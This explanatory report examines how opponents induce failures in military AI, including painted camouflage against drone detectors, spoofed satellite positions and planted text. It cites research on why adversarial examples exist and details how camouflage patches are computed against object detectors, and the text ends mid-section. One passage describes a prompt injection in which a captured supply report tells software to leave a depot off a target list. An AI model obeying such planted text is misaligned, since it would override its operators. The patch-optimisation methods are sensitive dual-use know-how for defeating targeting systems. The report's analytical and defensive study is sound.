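# Adversarially induced failure of military AI: camouflage patterns, injected radio signals and prompt injection

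## Learned systems in military use and how they fail on unfamiliar input

Armed forces use machine learning to find vehicles in drone video, sort radio signals, steer drones that have lost contact with their pilots and help staff officers with their reading. To train a model, developers give it many inputs with the right answers attached, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's parameters, or internal numbers, until its answers mostly match. The model works well on inputs that resemble these examples but can fail badly on others. An opponent can supply such unfamiliar inputs on purpose by painting a pattern on a truck, transmitting a specially shaped radio signal or planting a sentence in a document. An induced failure is an error that an opponent causes in a learned system by choosing its input, without changing the system itself.

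### From sensor to strike

In a composite engagement, a reconnaissance drone films a supply road. An object detector, a model that draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each a class and a confidence score, marks a truck under some trees. Elsewhere, a receiver picks up a burst of radio, and a signal classifier, a model trained on recorded transmissions, labels it a military data link. Software combines the two findings on a map. A command-and-control agent, which is a language model with tools that reads reports and drafts, recommends or issues military tasks, writes up the find and proposes a strike. An officer approves it. Several drones take off under a swarm controller, software that assigns targets and prevents collisions between the drones. In the last seconds, a detector on one drone keeps locating the truck as the drone dives.

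Most of these parts are in service somewhere. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes Delta, the Ukrainian cloud software that pools reports from drones, satellites and ground units. A linked program, Vezha, analyses battlefield video with an AI system called Avengers and passes targets to strike units. Ukraine also uses software from the American company Palantir to find gaps in Russian air defences and route drones through them, according to Army Recognition's *Ukraine's new AI-powered drone campaign across Crimea could collapse Russia's Southern Front*. The drone's computer can work out its position without GPS by comparing the roads, rivers and contours below it with stored satellite images, as the Ukrainian defence ministry explains in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system*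 (2026). Armed forces have also begun to use language models for staff work.

The value of human review depends on where it comes in the process. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, describes a hypothetical US force hunting for one valuable enemy asset with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted signals. People can look at only a small part of what such sensors collect, so the models screen everything and people check what the models flag. The enemy can hide the asset, causing false negatives (misses), or put out decoys, causing false positives (false alarms) until the reviewers run out of time. A reviewer can throw out a false alarm, but nobody reviews a truck that the detector missed unless another sensor picks it up.

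### Training, confidence and the threshold

To train a detector, people collect images, draw a box around each object of interest and label it with a class. The model then produces its own boxes and classes for the same images. A loss function measures how far these are from the human labels, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the loss. After many thousands of repetitions, the model can detect objects in images that nobody has labelled.

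Each box comes with a confidence score between 0 and 1. It looks like a probability, but nothing in ordinary training guarantees that boxes scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten, least of all on unfamiliar images. The system's designers or users also set a decision threshold, and the software ignores every box that scores below it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scene holds three military trucks and a farm trailer, and that the detector labels all four as trucks:

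| Object | Score | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck in the open | 0.91 | found | found | found |
| Truck in shade | 0.65 | found | found | missed |
| Farm trailer | 0.61 | false target | false target | ignored |
| Truck under netting | 0.42 | found | missed | missed |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses the netted truck and falsely reports the trailer as a target. Lowering the threshold recovers the netted truck but still reports the trailer. Raising it enough to exclude the trailer also excludes the truck in the shade. No threshold classifies all four objects correctly, because the trailer scores higher than one of the trucks.

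To hide the truck in the shade, an opponent only needs to lower its score from 0.65 to just under 0.5. The truck need not resemble anything else. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, gives a similar explanation for the high-contrast stripes on some Russian trucks, which may distort a vehicle's appearance enough to keep it below the level of certainty that a strike requires.

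Developers estimate a detector's error rate by testing it on labelled images held back from training. The resulting score depends on the kind of image in the test as well as on the model. It is a good estimate of performance in the field if the inputs there resemble the training distribution, meaning the range and frequency of inputs from which the system learned. Otherwise the inputs are out of distribution, and the score is a poor guide to performance. A model that is right on 99% of images from the training distribution can be wrong on every image in the field if all of them are like the 1% it gets wrong. Weather and geography change the inputs without regard to the model's weaknesses, whereas an opponent can deliberately search for cases that it gets wrong.

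The RAND team encountered a harmless version of this problem, with no attack involved. They filmed a Jeep from a drone in foliage and high desert and ran three detectors on the footage. None had a class for Jeeps, and two were not meant for desert scenes. All three put a box on the Jeep in most frames, but one often labelled it a building. Laboratory results also need careful interpretation. Zhang and colleagues note that academic models name the vehicle correctly more than 99% of the time in a well-known public set of military radar images, each cropped and centred on a single vehicle. When they trained a detector to find and name the same vehicles inside larger scenes, it scored 57% on the measure explained below. The two figures come from different tasks and are not directly comparable, but the second task is much closer to what a sensor over a battlefield has to do.

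Field reports describe similar failures. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes a demonstration in which light rain blurred the camera of a small attack drone and sent it off course for some 20 minutes before it recovered and found its practice target. In the same article, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington says Ukraine has huge amounts of drone footage for training, mostly from cheap analogue cameras. She says models trained on it can tell a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. The Institute for the Study of War cites footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment into a pile of debris. The institute treats this as a glitch, which is probably right, but video of a miss rarely shows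 whether an opponent caused it, so induced failures are hard to count in wartime.

### Measuring a failure

Average precision is a score from 0 to 1 for how well a detector finds objects without false alarms. It combines precision, the share of the detector's reports that are correct, with recall, the share of the real objects that it finds. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true object closely enough. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision, and average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. In the truck example, precision is 1 at the first and second trucks and 3/4 at the third, because the detector reports the trailer before the third truck. Average precision is therefore (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 3, or about 0.92. Researchers often report the mean over all classes, called mean average precision (mAP).

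The 57% above is a mAP, which covers every threshold and so shows damage that a count at one setting might hide. Zhang and colleagues then simulated a corner reflector, a small metal shape that appears as a bright spot on radar, at the centre of each vehicle, and the score fell to 32%. It stayed at 57% when the reflectors were scattered at random over the scene, so the loss depended on where they were placed. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors raised the score back to 56%.

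Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the target system makes the error the attacker wants. It is the most quoted figure in this field and an easy one to misread, for two reasons. Detectors also miss things unaided, so the rate means little without the miss rate for the same scene when no attack is present. And everything depends on what counts as an attempt. An attack that hides a vehicle in 99% of video frames sounds decisive, yet at 30 frames a second the vehicle reappears on average every 3.3 seconds, which the RAND team considers enough for software to build a track of its movement. (That average says nothing about how the good frames are spaced. If the one frame in a hundred comes in clumps, the gaps between them are longer.)

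### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the target model, including its parameters, and can calculate which changes to the input do the most harm. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals. A common approach in that case is to build a substitute model, compute an attack against it, and hope the attack also works on the target. Researchers call it transfer when an attack built on one model works on another.

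Zhang and colleagues tested how much the knowledge helps by trying five levels of it on a simple image classifier. The classifier was right 73% of the time on a standard collection of small photographs in ten everyday classes.

| What the attacker has | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including parameters (white-box) | 8% |
| Training data and model design | 10% |
| Model design only | 15% |
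| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither (black-box) | 18% |

Blind guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time, so even the attacker who knew nothing about the model brought its accuracy most of the way down to chance. When the team blurred the black-box attacker's training images to imitate a different sensor, accuracy under attack rose only to 20%. This is a toy system, and the attacker could alter the image's pixels directly, which an army trying to hide a truck from a drone cannot do. According to the RAND report, results will vary from case to case. Still, it seems likely that keeping a model secret generally gives some protection, but not much.

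In war the attacker will usually know something in between. The Kyiv Independent reports that much of Ukraine's visual AI relies on open-source software such as YOLOv8, a public object detector, so an opponent may start from the same design. Opponents also capture hardware. A drone that runs its detector on board has to carry the parameters, and the computer in one Russian drone that struck the city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 was not encrypted. According to *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), Ukrainian specialists could view the terrain images stored on the computer and work out from its code which kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise.

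All these attacks change the input to a finished model and leave the model itself unchanged. In data poisoning, which is outside the scope of this report, the attacker slips corrupted examples into the training set, so the model is flawed from the start. Poisoning requires access to the developer's data, and defending against it depends mostly on how developers collect and check that data.

### How much autonomy is in use

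Fielded drones mostly use autonomy for the last stretch of flight. The pilot picks a target on the screen and the software tracks it, so the drone can still hit the target after jamming (drowning a radio signal in noise) has cut its link to the pilot. The Kyiv Independent calls this fairly standard on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small craft that pilots steer through a live video feed, and compares it to focus tracking on a decent camera. One Ukrainian manufacturer says its version raised a brigade's hit rate from 20% to 80%, though the figure is preliminary and comes from the seller.

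In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale. Operators still had to identify the targets. A Ukrainian developer reported trouble with moving targets and FPV cameras that could not recognise anything at 500 metres. One exception by then was a Russian drone, launched in test groups of two to six, that reportedly selected its own targets and did not need an operator to authorise the strike.

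Guidance software has spread quickly since then. According to the newsletter Trench Art, it arrived at scale on FPV drones in 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* reports that Ukraine has used the longer-range drones to hit trucks and fuel tankers as far as 150 miles behind the front. The human role has changed more slowly. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, drawing on CSIS research, finds that no AI application in Ukrainian service covers the whole sequence from identifying a target to striking it. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard speaks of "task-level autonomy", meaning tracking, navigation and terminal guidance. In most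 reported cases, then, a person still authorises the strike.

Exceptions are becoming more common, mainly on the Russian side. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites Ukrainian examinations of a drone called the V2U, which lacks the parts an operator would need to control it and flies in groups that coordinate by visual markings. On 6 July 2026 a small Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and killed three civilians. Kramer reports that its operators had programmed it to reach that station, and that the onboard software then selected the exact target, most likely propane tanks. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same investigation, adds that it flew in a group of about six and that none of them was transmitting. A missing antenna shows that nobody was steering a drone, but not that the drone selected its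 own target, since one flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The claim of independent targeting therefore depends on the Ukrainian specialists' reading of the code. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers in two other recovered drones were its products.

Ukraine has also experimented with self-targeting systems. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a manufacturer's account of one test near Bakhmut two years earlier, in which ten quadcopters set to attack whatever they encountered killed two Russian soldiers. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing such systems in Crimea.

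In the most recent case, on 2 December 2026, Russia sent 29 jet-powered drones against Kyiv and its suburbs, killing nine people. In The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026), the presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov explains that one Ukrainian system had blocked the drones' satellite navigation and another their radio control. The drones then fell back on their own guidance and target selection and struck more or less anywhere. Beskrestnov notes that jamming can neither bring such a drone down nor direct it to a chosen area. It did cut off the Russian operator, the last person who could have overruled a false detection.

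## What counts as an induced failure: novelty, computed input, false data and planted instructions

In an induced failure, an opponent controls something a system senses, receives or reads, and so causes an output that is wrong for the system's job, while the system's code and parameters stay unchanged. The opponent need not have wanted that particular error. When Ukraine jammed the drones over Kyiv, it changed what they received but not their software. The jamming induced a failure if a jammed drone mistook a block of flats for a barracks, but not if its makers had set it to hit any large building. It is unclear from Beskrestnov's account whether the jamming induced a failure.

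An error caused by rain on a lens is not an induced failure, because no opponent put the rain there. Parking a truck in a barn does not induce a failure either. The camera receives nothing from the truck, so a detector designed to mark visible trucks makes no mistake when it leaves this one unmarked.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues define an adversarial example almost as broadly, as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. The input needs no special property, as long as an adversary supplied it. Much of the research, like the pages below, uses the term more narrowly to mean an input that someone computes to make a model err, usually with the model's gradients (which measure how each small change in the input affects the model's loss).

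### Average loss and worst loss

Let $x$ be an input, $y$ the output that the job calls for, $f$ the trained model and $L$ the loss. In a natural shift, snow or a new region replaces the training distribution $P$ with some other distribution $Q$. The quantity of interest is then the expected loss under $Q$, meaning the average over examples drawn at random from it:

$$R_{\text{shift}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(f(x),y)\big]$$

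An opponent does not draw at random. Let $A(x)$ be the set of all inputs that the opponent can produce in place of $x$. The quantity of interest is now the worst loss over that set, averaged over the situations in which the opponent gets to choose:

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)} L(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) write the adversarial loss this way, with $A(x)$ restricted to small changes. The opponent alters the input $x$ but not the correct label $y$, just as repainting a truck changes its appearance but not the fact that it is a truck.

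Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector finds 95% of ordinary trucks and 30% of trucks painted in a pattern new to it. Count a miss as a loss of 1 and a find as 0. If 2% of trucks carry the pattern by chance, overall recall is 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.30, or 93.7%. Out of 1,000 trucks the detector misses 63, and only 14 of those carry the pattern. The drop from 95% to 93.7% would look minor in test results. If the opponent paints every truck in the pattern, recall is 30% and the detector misses 700. Only the pattern's frequency differs between the two cases. If the opponent also has a second pattern, and the detector finds only 10% of trucks painted in it, the maximum in the formula selects that pattern and recall drops to 10%.

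Real battlefield conditions fall between the two formulas, because an opponent will have prepared some inputs and not others. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of image classifiers in which a model hardened against a particular attack made more mistakes than an ordinary model when nobody was attacking. The hardened model was the better choice only if attackers using that method were present at least 7.1% of the time.

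### Why a high test score is no guarantee

The argument that test accuracy cannot vouch for a system in front of an opponent has four premises.

1. A test score is an average over inputs drawn from the test distribution.
2. An average can be excellent while the model fails on every input of some rare kind.
3. An opponent can make a rare kind of input common.
4. Inputs that cause errors exist for the models in use, and opponents can find them.

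A high test score therefore puts no useful limit on the error rate that an opponent can cause. Premise 1 is true by definition, premise 2 is simple arithmetic, and the truck example illustrates premise 3. The argument therefore depends mainly on the evidence for premise 4, which is overwhelming for images that an attacker can edit directly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a very simple model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When they altered each digit by a computed amount that left it readable to people, the error rate rose to 99%. They compare such models to a Potemkin village because the models work well only on natural data. Gilmer and colleagues cite an artificial dataset on which an attacker could reliably find errors in a model that failed on fewer than one random input in a hundred million.

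The argument shows only that a detector comes with no guarantee, so it may still withstand everything a given enemy can try. The first objection is that an army with paint and plywood has a far smaller $A(x)$ than a researcher who edits pixels. Zhang and colleagues conclude that computed attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to US forces than academic work implies. The attacker needs to know a lot about the model, and one who had broken into the network to alter pixels could also do more destructive things. Gilmer and colleagues have a similar complaint about research on invisibly small changes. They point out that someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. They looked for a real system that an attacker could beat only with a change too small to see, and found no compelling example.

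Simple methods of this kind are also attacks, and some work very well. Gilmer and colleagues tested a digit classifier that was then the best defended of its type, hardened against small changes to every pixel, by drawing a line across the digit at a random angle. This took a median of six tries to find an error and required no knowledge of the model. In a military example reported by RFE/RL, Russian crews laid tyres on the wings of parked aircraft. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many vision models have difficulty recognising a plane in that state. Limited means do reduce the worst an enemy can do, perhaps by a lot, but the test score doesn't show by how much. Finding out requires listing what the enemy can do and testing the system against it.

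The other objection is that opponents deceive people too. Camouflage and smoke are much older than neural networks, and Gilmer and colleagues point out that some computed images also fool people who have little time to look. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands a perfect machine. In the RAND scenario, people can examine only a fraction of the imagery, so without a fallible detector, an image would often go unexamined.

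The objection does not restore the guarantee, though, and humans and machines often make different errors. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI specialist at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that a person easily sees through the striped paint that may defeat a classifier. Armies have centuries of experience with the mistakes human observers make, but very little with the mistakes models make. Ten thousand drones can carry identical copies of one detector, so a pattern that defeats one copy is likely to defeat them all, while ten thousand pilots will not all make the same mistake.

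### Four cases

The error can come about in quite different ways. The table sorts typical cases.

| Case | Unlike the training data? | Computed against a model? | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped paint on a truck | Yes | No | The detector has not learned this appearance |
| Computed patch on a truck | Yes, in appearance | Yes | The pattern pushes the detector's score down |
| False satellite position | Not in form | No | The content is untrue |
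| Text planted in a report | Not in form | Usually not | The writer has no authority to give instructions |

Some Russian trucks are now painted with stripes, a pattern that needs no computer to design. Humphreys explains in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) that zebra-striped trucks are unlikely to appear in training data, so a model may not recognise one. Retraining can fix this for one pattern, but Humphreys told RFE/RL that it would take thousands of images, after which the enemy could repaint. Developers can't simply make the detector more tolerant either. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy told the same outlet that a system trained on military buses should not extend the category to school buses.

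The designer of a computed patch uses a model to calculate which colours in which places most impair detection, and adjusts the pattern accordingly. The finished patch is also an unfamiliar object that covers part of the truck, so it may impair even a detector it was not aimed at. To tell the two effects apart, testers need to compare the patch with a plain one of the same size.

In spoofing, an opponent replaces a true radio signal with a false one that the receiver accepts, giving the drone a false satellite position. The coordinates have the usual format and a plausible value, so the drone's software may process them correctly and still steer to the wrong place (and, in a swarm, pass the error on to its neighbours). If the software has no other source for its position, a better model cannot help. A drone that really is at those coordinates receives exactly the same input, so the model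 must give both drones the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. A better model could help with striped paint, because any human observer can still see the truck.

Planted text can cause a failure without being false. Suppose a captured supply report contains a sentence telling any software that reads it to leave a certain depot off the target list. The grammar is normal and the depot may be real. The agent errs if it treats the sentence as an order when its job was only to summarise the report. Attackers can also compute the text they plant. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) mentions gibberish sequences that can be used to attack language models. These belong in the same category as the computed patch.

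### Does "out of distribution" cover the last two?

The best argument for calling false positions and planted text out of distribution is that a distribution includes combinations and frequencies as well as single values. A position over open sea and a camera view of forest may each be familiar, but the two never occurred together in training. More generally, reported positions in the training data nearly always matched the true ones. Once an opponent breaks that link, any accuracy measured while it held is out of date. Similarly, fuel reports rarely contain orders addressed to the reader. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) also uses the term broadly, describing training against attacks as minimising the worst case over out-of-distribution data.

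One objection is that "out of distribution" describes an input unlike what the system learned from. A false position on its own is exactly like a true one, so a filter that admits all true positions must also admit it. Planted instructions work because they are familiar. Language models learn from text full of instructions, and developers then train them to follow instructions. If every input that leads to an error counted as out of distribution, the term would not explain why any of them did. It would also suggest the wrong remedy, since training on a wider range of images may help with stripes but not with a lone false coordinate.

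The case against calling these inputs "out of distribution" is stronger, with one exception. When a drone can compare its reported position with a camera or a motion sensor, the combination of readings can be unfamiliar, so the term fits. Even then, it fits planted text badly. A developer could put planted instructions in distribution by adding a million of them to the training data, and still nobody could tell from the words alone who had the right to give orders. In all four cases, though, accuracy measured on inputs that no adversary had manipulated no longer applies.

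### Why adversarial examples exist

The computed patch is harder to classify than the table suggests. It looks unlike anything in the training data, but according to one influential account, computed changes work by imitating patterns that are common in that data. Researchers have argued about this since *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples". Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a photograph that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer. In one set of pictures, changes that were hard to see made the network label every image an ostrich. Random noise did far less harm. A network still correctly labelled about half of the handwritten digits that were so noisy people could hardly read them.

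Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the errors occur in "pockets" of extremely low probability. A test set almost never contains one, but one lies near almost every image. Their own transfer results fit poorly with this explanation. They trained two networks on separate halves of a digit collection and computed changes to fool the first. When they strengthened these changes somewhat, the second network got 43% of the altered digits wrong, compared with about 3% for random noise of the same strength. If the pockets were accidents of training, two networks with no training images in common should not share so many.

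Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation a year later. Much of a network behaves almost linearly, multiplying each input value by a weight and adding up the results. If every one of $n$ values changes by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, in the direction that the sign of its weight makes harmful, the sum moves by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values. With $\epsilon$ = 0.007 and every weight of size 0.01, the sum moves by about 10.5. If the changes had random signs, most would cancel and the sum would typically move by about 0.03. The account also explains transfer, because models trained for the same task end up with similar weights. When two quite different digit classifiers both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

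Later measurements count against the linear account as a full explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its altered version usually lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network is less linear along the direction of attack than along a random one. Salvatore and colleagues add that attacks which recalculate the direction at every step work better than single-step attacks, which would be odd if the network were close to linear.

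Ilyas and colleagues attributed these failures to the data rather than the model. With the two classes numbered +1 and −1, they call a feature (any number computed from the image) useful if its product with the class number is positive on average. It is robust if that product stays positive on average after an attacker makes the most damaging small change allowed. They claim that ordinary datasets contain many useful features that are not robust, and that models learn them because models learn whatever helps predict the label. To test this, they altered each training image slightly so that a standard model classified it as a randomly chosen class, then labelled the image with that class. An image that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new model trained only on these apparently mislabelled images classified 63.3% of normal test photographs correctly, across ten classes,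 compared with 95.3% after normal training. In a harsher version, every class had its own fixed wrong label, so the visible shapes were consistently paired with the wrong answer. The new model still got 43.7% right, where guessing would give 10%, so the tiny changes must have carried real information about the classes.

Research groups that set out as sceptics ended up replicating and extending the finding, according to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), but its interpretation has narrowed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues trained models on robust and non-robust features separately, using four methods. On one standard set of small photographs, robust features preserved at least 79% of the accuracy that the full images gave, whatever the method, while non-robust ones preserved as little as 31%. On a second set, the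 lowest figures were 67% for robust features and under 14% for non-robust ones. On both sets, non-robust features did far better when the model learned from labels than with any other method, so Li and colleagues regard them as shortcuts peculiar to one way of training. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which hardened models do better than standard ones, so such shortcuts can apparently mislead a model even without an attacker.

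Gorton and Lewis look inside the network instead. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons, which is called superposition. Each feature then slightly activates others. On normal input few features are active and the interference stays small, but an attacker can activate many at once so that it adds up. In toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, those with more superposition were more vulnerable, and training on attacked inputs reduced superposition. In a real image classifier they could test only the effect of such training, and only by an indirect measure. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this account with that of Ilyas and colleagues. In a toy network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, training on attacked inputs removed exactly the 70 weak ones. But Elimadi had defined the weak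 features as non-robust in advance, so the result illustrates the link more than it proves it.

Other explanations attribute these failures to the large number of input dimensions, and *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) offers experimental support. Salvatore and colleagues argue that the failures depend on how many of these dimensions the model's own categories fill. On small images with 3,072 values, the set of inputs that a standard network confidently assigned to any one class, such as cat, extended in about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of one class extended in about 20. A category that large passes close to every image. Across 18 networks, those with smaller categories were harder to fool. This is a correlation, and Salvatore and colleagues write that the field has reached no consensus.

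There seem to be two sorts of adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) separates those that exploit non-robust features from "bugs", which exploit quirks of one particular trained copy of a model. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues built examples that would not fool other copies of the same model, then cropped, flipped, slightly rotated and recoloured them at random. About 86% went back to the correct label. After the same changes, 95% of the examples from a standard attack kept the wrong label. These were small photographs altered pixel by pixel, so the percentages will not carry over to painted trucks. But a camera on a moving drone also crops, tilts and recolours the scene, and an enemy seldom has the exact copy of the model that the drone carries. A pattern meant for use in the field will therefore probably have to exploit features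 that many models share.

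## How camouflage patterns are computed against object detectors

Computing a camouflage pattern is like training a detector, except that the procedure keeps the model's parameters fixed and adjusts the colours of a pattern in the images until the detector stops reporting the object that carries it. Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues used this method in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) to hide aircraft from a detector that searches overhead images. Most of the team worked at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and some at the Dutch defence ministry. Theirs is an early military case, though they cite an earlier one in which a patch made an image classifier label a naval vessel as civilian.

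### The basic loop

The TNO team started with a square of random colours and repeated four steps:

1. Paste the patch onto every aircraft in a batch of images, with random changes of size, rotation, noise and contrast.
2. Run the detector and note the highest score it gives to any object in each image.
3. Calculate the gradient of that score for every pixel of the patch.
4. Change each pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the score, then take the next batch.

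Aircraft in overhead images can point in any direction, so the patches had to work at every rotation, and the finished ones were mostly rings. One patch served for all types of aircraft.

Since any patch also covers part of the aircraft, the team tested size-matched controls, squares of random noise as large as the patch. Their large patch was a fifth as wide and a fifth as high as the box around the aircraft. It cut average precision to 0.056, but noise of the same size already cut it to 0.523. With a patch half as wide, covering about 1% of the box, noise left average precision at 0.940 and the computed pattern cut it to 0.378. The small patch is the better evidence that the pattern itself matters, because so little of the loss comes from covering the aircraft. A large patch laid beside the aircraft did much less, lowering the figure from 0.990 with noise to 0.833. (The team counted the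 detector's own finds in the unaltered images as correct, so it started from a perfect 1.)

Adhikari and colleagues did not print the patch. They expected a printed one to work about as well, because the random changes in the first step imitate real recording conditions.

### One pattern for many views

Those random changes are a simple form of expectation over transformation, a method that Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced because computed changes often stopped working when the camera moved. Applied to camouflage, the method looks for the pattern $p^*$ with the lowest average score over many viewing conditions:

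$$p^{*}=\arg\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,s\big(D(R(p,c))\big)\big]$$

Here $c$ is one combination of viewpoint, light and distance, drawn from a range $C$. $R$ renders the object with pattern $p$ under those conditions, $D$ is the detector, and $s$ is the score it gives the object. Averaging over every possible view is impossible, so each step uses a few views drawn at random.

In the adversarial loss given earlier, the opponent picks the worst input separately for each situation, but someone painting a truck has to choose one pattern before knowing where the camera will be. One pattern for all views can never do better on average than a separate pattern for each view, and it usually does worse. This is one reason results on edited photographs overstate the danger from paint.

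Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of conditions generally required larger changes to the image. In simulation, their altered flat images received the intended wrong label in 96.4% of random views, and their patterned three-dimensional objects did in 83.4%. They also 3D-printed a toy turtle, which an image classifier called a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in 2.

A pattern that gives a low average detection score can still leave a vehicle detectable from some directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone may see a truck from five directions and that the detection threshold is 0.5. Pattern A lowers the truck's score to 0.1 from four directions but leaves it at 0.9 from the fifth, an average of 0.26. Pattern B gives 0.3 from every direction. Choosing the pattern with the lowest average would select A, even though a drone circling the truck would detect it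 from the fifth direction and would miss it from all five if it wore pattern B.

Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, found this problem in three existing methods, all of which failed at similar angles. They attribute the failures to the shape of the vehicle and the parts left unpainted. To fix this, they keep a running score of how hard each set of conditions is for the pattern and sample the hard ones more often, which pushes the optimisation towards the worst case. This reduced the average precision of six detectors under their attack from 0.097 to 0.068.

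Patterns work less reliably in conditions their designers left out. *AdvSerial* (2026) notes that even a small shift in camera angle or pose can sharply reduce a patch's success. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) retested three published vehicle patterns in varied simulated weather and with a moving camera, and all three lost some of their effect. It also criticises the common practice of pasting a pattern onto a finished image, where it does not respond properly to the light and may shift by a few pixels between frames. *ALLUDE* argues that this makes attacks look stronger than they are. In 14 of the 100 simulated set-ups it used to test new attacks, the detector missed the object even with no attack, so a success rate that counted those misses would have been too high.

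### What each constraint costs

Without further constraints, the optimisation produces something like coloured static. Attackers add terms to the loss to make the pattern usable, but each term makes it somewhat less effective against the detector. A printability term penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) bases this limit on measured ink gamuts, the ranges of colour that real inks can produce. A smoothness term penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, because fine detail is difficult to paint and blurs at a distance.

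*Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much stricter limits weaken the attacks. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory, computed patterns for simulated cars seen from above, then tested them in the graphics software used for the computation and in a more realistic program. The percentages are the net share of previously detected cars that the detectors missed once the cars carried the pattern.

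| Pattern | Software used to compute it | More realistic software |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 96% | 70% |
| Coarse blocks, about 15 cm on the roof | 95% | 64% |
| Windows and similar parts left clear | 76% | 44% |
| Coarse blocks, clear windows, few colours, chosen by the optimisation | 68% | 42% |
| Coarse blocks, clear windows, five colours fixed in advance | 13% | 45% |
| Random coarse blocks in fixed colours | 3% | 20% |

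Using coarse blocks weakens the camouflage only slightly, which is a problem for defenders because a crew could apply the blocks as stickers. Leaving the windows clear weakens it far more. The pattern with five fixed colours is the most practical, but its two results are hard to reconcile. Random blocks in fixed colours hid 20% of the cars in the realistic software, so almost half of the optimised pattern's 45% may have nothing to do with the optimisation. This comparison is rough because the random blocks also covered the windows. The detectors were also weak. They were trained on simulated images and reached an average precision of only 0.50 to 0.63 on real photographs, compared with more than 0.80 for detectors trained on real photographs.

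### Covering a whole vehicle

A drone can't see a flat patch from the other side of the vehicle. Covering the whole vehicle solves this, but the attacker then needs to know how each spot of paint affects each pixel in the image. A differentiable renderer provides this information, which an ordinary game engine does not, so the attacker can compute the gradient from the detector's score back through the image to the paint.

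*TACO* (Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli, 2024) used such a renderer on a digital model of the M923, a US Army truck, and added a neural network trained to imitate the light and shadow of a modern game engine. The pattern covered the body and tarpaulin but not the wheels, bumper or exhaust. Minimising the loss lowered the score of every class in any box over the truck, so that the detector would not report the truck as something else. They computed the pattern against YOLOv8, the public detector that the Kyiv Independent mentions in Ukrainian use, and then tested it on other detectors. The table gives average precision at simulated locations not used in the optimisation.

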